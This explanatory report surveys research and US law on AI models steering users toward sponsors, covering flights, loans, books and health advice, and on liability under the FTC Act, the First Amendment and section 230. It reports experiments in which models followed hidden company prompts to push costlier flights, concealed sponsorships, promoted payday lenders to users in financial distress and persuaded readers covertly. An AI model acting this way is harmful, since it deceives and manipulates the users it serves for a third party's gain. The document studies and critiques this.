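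Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The models were partly following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that they favour sponsors on their own initiative. But it shows that a company would need only a mild request, in text that users never see, to make most of the models recommend paying about twice as much.

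Users who mentioned a well-paid occupation got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, against 48.6% for those with a disadvantaged background. To separate the user's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the commission, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission in dollars

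Here α is the model's basic tendency to favour the sponsor, β measures how much it responds to the extra cost relative to the user's wealth, and γ measures how much it responds to the company's earnings. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% moved the sponsored rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 moved it by about 80 points. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that a small commission means weak steering, because the size of the payment may hardly matter once the company has told the model to favour the sponsor.

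In another test, the user asked to book a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model suggested a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. On average, 65% of the replies that did so failed to disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price. The researchers found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, but some models oversold the sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast described it more favourably than the requested one in about 95% of the replies that mentioned it, and Qwen 3 Next in about 66%. Because the researchers picked the sponsors at random, an even-handed assistant should have done so at most half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one, yet it left out the sponsorship almost every time it mentioned such a flight.

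The 65% is less reliable than it looks because Wu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the replies. When Maier and colleagues ran three such classifiers over the same 1,000 replies from their own tests, two each marked about a third as hiding a sponsorship, and the other marked only 5%. The classifiers agreed much better on whether a reply mentioned the sponsored flight.

The harmful-product test is the closest in this research to the unproven-treatment case. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders (which make short-term loans at very high cost) when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model could have followed that instruction exactly by not mentioning the lenders. Of ten models, only Claude 4.5 Opus almost always left the lenders out. The others recommended them at least 60% of the time,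 and some every time.

This seems to conflict with Omar's finding that advertisements did not push models toward bad drugs, but the two experiments differ in both subject and method. Models may be more careful about medicine than about loans, or an instruction from the company may influence them more than an advertisement does. Neither experiment can separate these explanations. That would require testing models with an instruction in the system prompt to promote an unproven treatment.

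### A sentence that removes the effect

Maier and colleagues ran their replication on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53%. The researchers then added one sentence of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's message, asking the assistant to put all the flights in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rates fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models.

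The table probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because the same sentence also told the model how to choose. A version that asked only for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, without a table, brought the open-weight models down to 2.4%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective and left them at 20.1%.

A provider's own instructions are a less dependable remedy. Instructing GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer cut its sponsored rate from 45% to 26%. Wu and colleagues had found that such instructions could change most models' recommendations, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsor more than 90% of the time even when told to put the customer first. A company that wrote "act in the user's interest" into its system prompt would still have to test whether the instruction worked.

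The user's sentence probably wouldn't work as well for health. The traveller had two flights with printed prices and could say what "acceptable" meant, but someone with a painful knee doesn't have a list of treatments. The assistant would draw up the table itself, and it could leave out exercise or describe the stem-cell injection as acceptable. The user would also need to suspect that the assistant was steering them, or at least know to use the sentence, before asking.

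The replication confirmed the payday-loan result. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. A computer counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so it could have counted warnings as promotions, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Maier and colleagues argue that asking for a comparison wouldn't protect a user in such distress, who is in no position to shop around. That is plausible, but they tested this request only on flights, so its effect on loan recommendations is unknown.

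### Whether people follow steered advice, and whether they notice

A biased recommendation does harm only if people follow it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether they do in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asking 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some participants used a search page and others chatted with one of five models. The researchers picked a fifth of the search results at random as "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

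| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

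The accuracy score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

When the chat model only showed sponsored books first, participants chose them slightly more often than with the search page, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the model was told to persuade, they chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time, almost three times as often as with search. This increase was similar for all five models.

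The labels had no statistically significant effect (61.2% versus 55.5%), but the margins of error leave room for anything from no benefit to a reduction of about 12 points. The researchers also recruited the two groups a few weeks apart. Still, more than half of the people who had received a warning and could see the labels chose what the chatbot was promoting. A label marks a product as sponsored without disclosing that the surrounding argument is one-sided.

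The models rarely invented facts about the books. They wrote longer and warmer descriptions of the sponsored books, linked those books to the reader's tastes, and attached caveats to the others. Conversations in which the model criticized the alternatives were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice, but this is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which tactics the model used. An assistant in the costlier-equivalent case could similarly dwell on the generic drug's side effects and the subscription's convenience, and each sentence might be accurate.

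Participants who had been steered also didn't seem to regret it much. When offered a dollar for their book, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. A lack of complaints would therefore be weak evidence in a provider's favor.

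Salvi and colleagues used books costing less than $10, so their results may not apply to a $5,000 procedure. People may check a medical recommendation more carefully because more is at stake, or rely on it more because they can't judge it themselves. Salvi and colleagues also tested a single session, while someone with a chronic illness might consult the same assistant for months.

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an older experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot for general questions. The chatbot either carried no advertising or worked product recommendations into its answers, with or without a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, about half of the participants noticed no advertising. Participants rated answers with undisclosed advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none, but found the advertising manipulative once they learned of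 it. Several people asked the chatbot to find out more instead of clicking on the disclosure. An assistant's reply when a user asks who pays for its advice could therefore matter as much as a disclosure label.

### How far the results reach today's assistants

Only one of these sponsorship experiments concerned medicine, and companies have since replaced many of the models with newer ones.

| Experiment | Subject | How the sponsor's interest reached the model | Models tested include |
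|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's team | Drugs | Labelled advertisement in the input | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Flights, homework help, loans | System prompt | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus |
| Maier and colleagues | Flights, homework help, loans | System prompt | GPT-4o, Qwen3.6 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Books | Instruction to persuade | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
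| Tang and colleagues | General questions | Instruction to include a product | GPT-4o |

None of the experiments reproduces ChatGPT's arrangement, in which advertisements are separate from the answer. The closest is the chat that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, which barely changed what people chose. A separate advertisement may therefore influence people much less than an answer that favors the sponsor.

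By November 2026, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, were testing successors such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, though without any sponsor. Newer models may resist sponsors better, but it isn't safe to assume so. Wu and colleagues found that larger Claude and Gemini models protected users better than smaller ones, but that larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models did worse. A model may also change while keeping its name. Maier and colleagues measured a lower sponsored rate for GPT-4o than the original figures implied, and suspect that OpenAI had since changed the model. The older results remain relevant to conversations from when those models were in use.

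A developer could also train a preference for a sponsor into the model, which would leave no trace in the input or the system prompt. These experiments leave out that possibility. Wu and colleagues mention it but tested only prompts.

### Steering that nobody paid for

Advice can lean in one direction without a sponsor. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial that began in June 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. The researchers randomly selected about two thirds of the hospital's doctors. Patients who booked an appointment online with one of these doctors had a one-in-two chance of being offered a medical chatbot to use beforehand. The main analysis covers 11,666 completed visits to these doctors and compares patients who were offered the chatbot with those who weren't.

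The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had access. When they did use it, prescribing fell by an estimated 27 points and testing rose by an estimated 16.

The chat logs show a matching tilt toward tests. When the chatbot discussed tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. It usually added a warning when it discussed ordinary medicines, and nearly always did for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. Patients mentioned tests in only 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 58.2% of its replies. The researchers also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all of them recommended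 tests far more freely than medicines.

Chen and colleagues attribute the tilt to liability. A developer might face a lawsuit over a harmful drug recommendation, while patients and insurers bear the cost of an unnecessary test. If they are right, the advice serves an aim other than the user's, and it counts as steering even though no third party paid. Caution about medicines varied widely between models, which the researchers take as a sign that it reflects design choices and not just medical evidence. But companies also train their models on different data, and some of the variation comes from wording. GPT-4o often wrote that a doctor "may prescribe" something, which the researchers counted as a recommendation without caution. Testing before treating is also ordinary medical practice, as is being wary of antibiotics in a country with well-documented overprescribing.

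The trial randomised access to the chatbot but not the tilt in its advice, so some of the effect may come from patients arriving better informed. Patients with access to the chatbot spent less on medicines, and the researchers found no significant change in total spending. They could not tell whether patients were better or worse off.

Other habits could favour particular sellers without any payment. Flathers and colleagues put 19 mental health cases to 41 models, wording each as if it came from a clinician, a relative or the patient. When the models named the antidepressant sertraline, they used the brand name Zoloft, alone or beside the generic name, in 17% of answers to clinicians and 35% of answers to patients. When a user with ordinary, passing stress asked about apps, the models recommended the commercial meditation app Headspace 84% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether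 marketing had shaped these answers or the models were just using names that lay people know. They also cite an audit in which models recommended care that cost about three times as much as the care that treating physicians chose.

These habits make it harder to answer the investigator's second question, whether the payment changed the recommendation. An assistant that often recommends an expensive brand may have done so before the manufacturer paid anyone. In the unproven-treatment case, the $500 commission would look much more suspicious if the assistant had recommended exercise until the week the contract took effect.

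## Is a chatbot's answer advertising, and who is responsible for it under US law?

A provider accused of selling its advice can argue, without discussing the advice itself, that the answer was not an advertisement, that the First Amendment protects it, that a 1996 internet law shields the provider, or that another company is responsible. Judges have been sceptical of most of these arguments, but almost none of those cases involved medical advice.

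### Two provisions of the FTC Act

Section 5 applies to business practices in general, not only to advertisements. The furnace company's refusal to reassemble its customers' furnaces, for example, was not an advertisement. An assistant that is free to use can still be part of a business. A misleading answer about a treatment and a decision to conceal a commission therefore both fit the wording of section 5.

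Section 12 is narrower because it covers only false advertisements. Since 1994, these have included advertisements for services as well as for products such as drugs, and an injection at a clinic is at least a service. The section also applies to anyone who causes someone else to disseminate the advertisement. Congress defined a false advertisement as one that misleads in a material respect, through statements or omissions, but never defined "advertisement".

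The FTC loses little if section 12 doesn't apply, because every violation of section 12 also violates section 5. Section 12 mainly adds a criminal penalty, which can apply if the product may injure people's health or the advertiser meant to mislead. Companies that merely carry advertising are exempt from that penalty if they identify the advertiser when the FTC asks, so it could be easier to prosecute the clinic than the assistant's provider.

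### When a recommendation is commercial speech

The First Amendment limits how the government may use section 5. Commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a sale, gets weaker protection than other speech. Since *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court has let governments ban misleading commercial speech. They may restrict truthful commercial speech about a lawful product only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Noncommercial speech can be protected even when it is false.

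The leading case on distinguishing commercial from noncommercial speech is *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983). Youngs, a condom manufacturer, wanted to mail leaflets to the public about venereal disease and contraception, including one that hardly mentioned the company. The Supreme Court classed the leaflets as commercial speech because Youngs conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to a product, and Youngs had an economic motive for sending them. None of these features was enough on its own, but the Court said that not all of them had to be present. Youngs still won, because the leaflets were truthful and the ban on mailing them was too broad.

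These factors give different results for the kinds of text that a user might see in an assistant:

| *Bolger* factor | Labelled advertisement below the answer | Recommendation that earns a commission | Recommendation with no payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising format | Yes | No | No |
| Names a product or seller | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economic motive for the message | Yes | Probably | Only a general wish to keep users |

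The middle column is the hard one, and *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021) is probably the closest precedent. NutriSearch published a guide to nutritional supplements that it presented as independent. Ariix, a supplement company, alleged that the guide's author had rigged the ratings for a competitor that secretly paid him. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case continue. It held that the guide could be commercial speech, even though it looked like a reference book, because the alleged payments would have made it a disguised promotion. The judges distinguished these payments from the ordinary wish to sell copies, which newspapers and novelists share.

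The decision addressed only Ariix's allegations, and one judge dissented. A provider can also still argue that the commission was not the reason for the recommendation if nobody passed the sponsor's interest on to the model. Whether the First Amendment protects the chatbot's answer may therefore depend on evidence that the payment changed the advice, which the Anti-Kickback Statute doesn't require.

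### Books, newsletters and personal advice

The FTC has traditionally left the contents of books alone. Under a 1971 policy, usually called the mirror-image doctrine, the agency ordinarily doesn't challenge an advertisement for a book that only repeats the book's contents and attributes them to the author. A publisher may quote an author's belief that garlic cures colds without proving that it does. The policy doesn't cover a book that somebody uses to sell another product, such as the author's own garlic pills.

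Kevin Trudeau, a television salesman, tested the limits of this freedom. A 2004 settlement with the FTC banned him from making infomercials for most products but let him advertise books, as long as he didn't misrepresent their contents. In 2007 he promoted a weight-loss book on television, saying that its method was easy and that people could eat whatever they liked afterward. The book actually called for injections of a prescription hormone and a phase of eating 500 calories a day. The courts held him in contempt and ordered him to pay $37.6 million, and a judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison. He was punished for how he advertised the book and remained free to publish it.

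Private plaintiffs have also struggled to hold publishers liable for errors in books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

Someone who asks an assistant for the usual treatments for knee arthritis gets something like an encyclopedia page. But the assistant can also ask how long the knee has hurt and then name a nearby clinic, which a book can't do. The Supreme Court considered a similar difference in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, had barred Christopher Lowe from the business after he was convicted of several offences, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. The Court held that he didn't have to register as an adviser,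 because every subscriber got the same newsletter and none got advice tailored to a portfolio. It also described the publications Congress had exempted as disinterested, unlike a tout's promotional material.

A personal recommendation for which the assistant takes a commission fails both tests. An unpaid personal recommendation fails only the first, and an unpaid general answer looks much like Lowe's newsletter. But the Court was interpreting a statute about investment advisers and did not decide how far the Constitution protects personal advice, though it came closer to addressing that question this year.

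### Free speech for professionals and for chatbots

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who used only conversation in her work, challenged a state law that banned counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech according to viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it far more strictly. They reasoned that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it treatment, and that it keeps the same protection when the speaker holds a professional licence.

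A state that wanted to dictate which treatments an assistant may favour would now have a harder time defending its law as a regulation of medical practice. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will limit such arguments well beyond conversion therapy. It matters much less for a consumer protection case about a paid recommendation. The justices kept the traditional exception for fraud and the more lenient review of laws that require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. They also distinguished malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. (States can separately accuse a company of practising without a licence, as Kentucky's attorney general did in substance in January, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*.)

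After *Chiles*, First Amendment protection depends less on whether advice is personal and more on whether somebody paid for it. A false but unpaid answer may be hard to punish. The FTC can prove deception without showing intent, but it can rely on that easier standard only for commercial speech. An honest mistake in ordinary speech isn't commercial, and it isn't fraud either, because fraud generally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

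All this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech, which courts have not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) reports that she thought the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

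The mother's lawyers had argued that speech requires a human being who intends to express something. They cited an old case about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners charged people to hear him. According to the National Constitution Center, the appeals court in that case had joked that Blackie could speak for himself if he had any rights to assert. The company's better argument was based on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The Free Speech Center notes that Conway accepted that the company could assert this right, which doesn't depend on whether a machine has rights.

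Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that early stage, and the parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could review her decision. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, and that the alternative is letting the government decide which answers AI may give. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense against a lawsuit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

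Building a case on *Garcia* would be risky for an investigator. It would be safer to assume that the output is speech and show that the particular answer was misleading commercial speech, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is why people defamed on Facebook generally can't sue Facebook. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that *another* "information content provider" supplied. The statute defines that term to include anyone responsible for creating or developing the information, even in part. A clinic that writes its own advertisement is such a provider, so section 230 would probably protect OpenAI if it displayed the advertisement. It is disputed whether that protection also covers text that the assistant's own model writes.

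Those who think section 230 should apply argue that a model's answers recombine information from the third parties whose writing it learned from, or that the user co-creates an answer by requesting it. The argument is strongest when an assistant searches the web and quotes a clinic's page word for word, much as a search engine displays an extract.

However, former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote section 230, told Reason that it doesn't cover generated content, and the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer agree. In response to the remix argument, an article in the Daily Journal points out that people value generative AI because it produces fresh text, and that a plaintiff may be able to prove that a false claim didn't exist before the chatbot made it. The words "in part" also support this view, since the provider's model at least helps to write the answer, even if the user's question prompted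 it.

The most relevant ruling of 2026 is *Bouck v. Meta*, about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The victims alleged that the fraudsters had used Meta's generative AI tool to produce text and images. 43(B)log's *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) explains that a Reuters journalist had asked the tool for an advertisement about earning 10% a week, and the tool added a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". In March, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in northern California, held that section 230 did not protect Meta if its tool had created some of the false statements.

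On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar complaint because the victims alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements the fraudsters wrote. An assistant that recommends a clinic in its own words is far closer to the tool in *Bouck* than to the algorithms in *Suddeth*. The tool in *Bouck* at least started from an advertiser's message, while an assistant may write the whole recommendation.

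Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because a federal statute bars most such state-law claims when they concern securities. That statute doesn't cover claims about knee injections, so it wouldn't help an assistant's provider. But the March ruling came from a trial court that had to assume the allegations were true, and other courts need not follow it. In August, the law firm Crowell & Moring still called section 230's application to such AI outputs a question of first impression in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026).

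Some companies seem reluctant to test whether section 230 protects chatbot output. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not relied on section 230 in *Garcia*. Google didn't raise it either in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), when it asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss a suit over its chatbots' false claims that the activist Robby Starbuck had committed crimes. Google disputed damages, publication and its own state of mind, and assumed for the purposes of the motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory. The judge let the case proceed. A company may have tactical reasons to save a defence for later, so we can conclude little from its decision not to raise one.

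The First Amendment and section 230 also weaken each other as defences, because a provider has to call the answer its own speech to invoke the First Amendment on its own behalf, but somebody else's information to invoke section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and therefore fell outside section 230.

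Section 230 is becoming less useful as a defence even where it is available. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit held in August that it is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued. That makes it harder for a company to appeal before trial. In the Massachusetts attorney general's suit against Meta, the state's highest court read section 230 so narrowly that it may hardly apply there any more, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026). Section 230 has never limited federal criminal law, so it is no defence to a federal prosecution for kickbacks.

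### Provider, seller and model developer

If the answer is the provider's own statement, the provider is responsible for it under section 5 even if no employee knew what the model would write. In *FTC Outlines Five Don’ts for AI Chatbots*, the lawyers Culp, Harned and Rovai advise companies that they must make sure their chatbots' output is true and not misleading. Seeborg reasoned similarly about automation in *Bouck*, where Meta said that it couldn't have known about the fraud because software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. He replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then claim ignorance.

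43(B)log objects that this part of his ruling treats a company that screens advertisements by machine worse than one that doesn't screen them at all. Seeborg also relied on how absurd the advertisements were, since one offered daily returns of 30% to 40%. A clinic's advertisement for a knee treatment may look respectable, which would make it harder to infer that a provider knew it was false.

A seller is responsible for its own advertisements, even if it pays someone else to make the claims. An intermediary can be liable too. LeadClick ran a network of online marketers who earned a commission for each customer they found, and some of them promoted weight-loss products on fake news sites. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York held LeadClick liable under section 5 because it knew about the deception and either took part in it or had the authority to control it. The court also rejected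 its section 230 defence. LeadClick didn't sell the products or write most of the fake news. An AI provider has considerably more control, because it writes the system prompt and runs the model.

Sometimes the seller runs the assistant. A clinic that puts a chatbot on its website is the provider, even if it rents the model from an AI developer, because the clinic offers the assistant to the public. It can't blame the software for the chatbot's answers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. In August the Ninth Circuit reached a comparable conclusion about the federal hacking law, finding that a person, not an AI agent, does the accessing. Techdirt points out that the hard part is deciding which person that is.

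The developer that rents out the model is further removed from the chatbot's answer. The FTC can pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive, and in 2024 it used this theory against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025 because it concluded that a tool's potential for misuse was not enough. A developer that only supplies a general-purpose model therefore faces little risk from the current FTC, but one that helps a clinic write a deceptive system prompt faces greater risk. Private plaintiffs may also be able to sue the developer. In *Garcia*, Conway allowed claims against Google to proceed, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of Character.AI.

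### When the FDA's rules on drug promotion apply

A separate law, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, regulates prescription-drug advertisements that a manufacturer, packer or distributor issues "or causes to be issued". These advertisements must summarise the drug's side effects and the conditions under which patients should not take it, and present risks and benefits in fair balance. The manufacturer also may not promote uses that the FDA hasn't approved. For the matters these rules cover, Congress exempted prescription-drug advertising from section 12 of the FTC Act, but section 5 still applies.

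Responsibility depends mainly on whether the manufacturer caused the answer. In its 2014 draft guidance on interactive media, the FDA looked at whether a company controls or influences the content, even on a website it doesn't own. The agency would not hold a company responsible if it gave only financial support and had no other influence. A manufacturer that gave an unrestricted grant to the developer of a medical assistant would therefore probably not be responsible for its answers. The manufacturer probably would be responsible if it paid the developer to recommend a named drug, or if a contract let it supply wording for the system prompt.

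A manufacturer that paid for such answers could hardly comply with the FDA's rules on promotion. Companies must send the FDA their promotional material when they first use it, but an assistant writes new material for every user. Each answer would also have to describe the risks fairly, but the models in the drug-advertisement experiment by Omar's team tended to repeat the sponsor's arguments.

Two common arrangements generally fall outside these rules. The first is a campaign that discusses a disease but names no drug, which is not a drug advertisement. If it appeared below an answer in which the assistant named the sponsor's drug, though, the FDA would have to decide whether to treat the campaign and the answer as a single message. The second is a recommendation paid for by a telehealth company on its own account, when the company only prescribes the drug and is not its manufacturer, packer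 or distributor. The rules may apply if the company is acting for the manufacturer, which is another reason to obtain both contracts.

### The three test cases

In the *unproven-treatment case*, section 5 plainly covers the conduct. Section 12 also covers it if a court accepts that a recommendation made for a $500 commission is an advertisement, and *Ariix* suggests that it might. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and section 230 probably doesn't protect the provider, because the model wrote the recommendation. The FTC could pursue both companies, the provider for its own statement and the clinic for causing it. The provider's best defense is to show that the commission didn't affect the answer, which would make it ordinary speech. The clinic may also face action from the FDA, which treats many stem-cell products as drugs that need approval. The Ninth Circuit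 upheld that position in 2024 against clinics that injected patients with cells from their own fat.

In the *costlier-equivalent case* the recommendation is also likely to be commercial speech, but everything in it is true, so the government would struggle to justify a ban on recommending a lawful $250 subscription. It could more easily require the provider to disclose the $50 a month, which is an uncontroversial fact. Section 230 is a poor defence because the complaint would concern the provider's own failure to disclose its contract rather than information supplied by a third party. The FDA's advertising rules would probably not apply unless a manufacturer was behind the telehealth company's payments.

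The *unpaid-error case* reverses the provider's position. Section 230 still probably doesn't protect the provider, and no clinic shares the responsibility, since clinics whose marketing ended up in the training data didn't ask for the recommendation. But without a payment the answer is hard to call an advertisement, and the provider can compare itself to Putnam, the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia. The comparison is imperfect because the provider's own model wrote the advice for one person, and a court might find that the provider had a duty of care that Putnam did not. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI on similar facts. He alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

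The Trudeau litigation suggests that when an assistant makes a wrong recommendation nobody paid for, the FTC would do better to examine how the provider advertised the assistant. The agency did this with DoNotPay, which had promoted its AI service as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Similarly, a provider that promises doctor-quality advice is making a commercial claim about its own product, even if nobody pays for any of the recommendations.

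## Judging a generated health claim by the FTC's evidence standard

If a recommendation counts as advertising, the FTC only has to prove that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence when making the claim. When nobody has tested the treatment properly, that is much easier than proving that the treatment fails.

The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022) explains how the agency's staff judge health claims. It doesn't have the force of law, but it draws on more than 200 cases that the FTC has settled or litigated since 1998.

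### From the wording to the evidence

FTC staff begin by listing every claim that reasonable consumers would take from an advertisement, including those it only implies. A seller who truthfully reports that 90% of cardiologists take a vitamin also implies that the vitamin is good for the heart, and needs evidence for both claims. Judges can usually recognise an implied claim themselves, but if the implication is unclear they may want a survey of how consumers understood the advertisement.

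Staff then ask how much evidence experts in the field would expect. This depends on the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, how hard it is for buyers to check the claim, and how feasible the research is. A claim about a $5,000 knee injection needs strong evidence, because patients can't easily tell whether the injection worked and may put off a treatment that works.

For most health benefits, FTC staff expect randomised controlled trials, which assign patients by chance to the treatment or a comparison group. One of their examples shows why. A company tests a protein shake on 200 people with osteoarthritis. After 90 days, those who drank it have milder symptoms than when they started, but so do those in the comparison group. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the shake helped. The company then searches its data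 and finds a benefit among patients with the mildest disease. Staff reject this evidence too, because anyone who examines enough subgroups is likely to find a benefit in one of them by chance.

Evidence other than clinical trials is seldom enough. FTC staff accept observational studies only if experts in the field do and trials aren't feasible. They never accept patients' testimonials or a practitioner's impressions of patients on their own. A seller can't rely on a medical organisation's recommendation either. For example, a brain-training company that accurately quotes a respected institution's advice to keep mentally active still needs a trial of its own program. A health claim from an assistant may therefore sound better supported than it is when it repeats a medical society's advice.

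### How many trials the FTC can demand

From 2003 to 2010, the juice company POM Wonderful cited studies in its advertising that supposedly showed its pomegranate products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, one advertisement promised that a daily glass could reduce plaque in the arteries by up to 30%, and the FTC found that POM had selected favourable results and ignored unfavourable ones. The FTC barred POM from making further disease claims without at least two randomised trials.

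POM appealed to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), the judges upheld the finding of deception but rejected the demand for two trials. They thought the FTC hadn't justified the two-trial requirement under the First Amendment, since a blanket rule could suppress a truthful claim that one good trial supports. POM still needs at least one trial for future disease claims, and Mondaq's *Court Affirms FTC's Restriction on Health and Disease-Related Claims by POM Wonderful* notes that the court left open whether two might be justified in other circumstances.

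The 2022 guidance sets no minimum number of studies, though staff give more weight to results that independent researchers have replicated. Some industry lawyers think staff still ask for too much. *Misguided*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, objects that staff used to call randomised trials the most reliable evidence and now accept nothing else. This slightly exaggerates their position, given the exception for observational studies, but a court might well accept less than staff want. The dispute hardly affects the unproven-treatment case, because researchers can run randomised trials of knee injections and the clinic has no good evidence of any kind.

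### The Stem Cell Institute of America

The closest real match to the unproven-treatment case is a 2021 suit by the FTC and the state of Georgia against the Stem Cell Institute of America, two related companies, and the institute's founders, Steven Peyroux and Brent Detelich. One of the companies ran a clinic that charged around $5,000 per joint for injections made from birth tissue, such as placenta. From 2017 to 2019, at least 485 people paid the clinic a total of $3.35 million, and 335 of them were 60 or older.

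The institute also taught other clinics to sell the injections. At first it charged them $400 for each injection they gave, close to the $500 commission in the test case. In a sister company's training video, Peyroux and an employee rehearsed how to answer a customer who asked for more data. They would mention that published studies existed, then suggest that the customer should really be asking what results the clinic had seen in people with similar knees.

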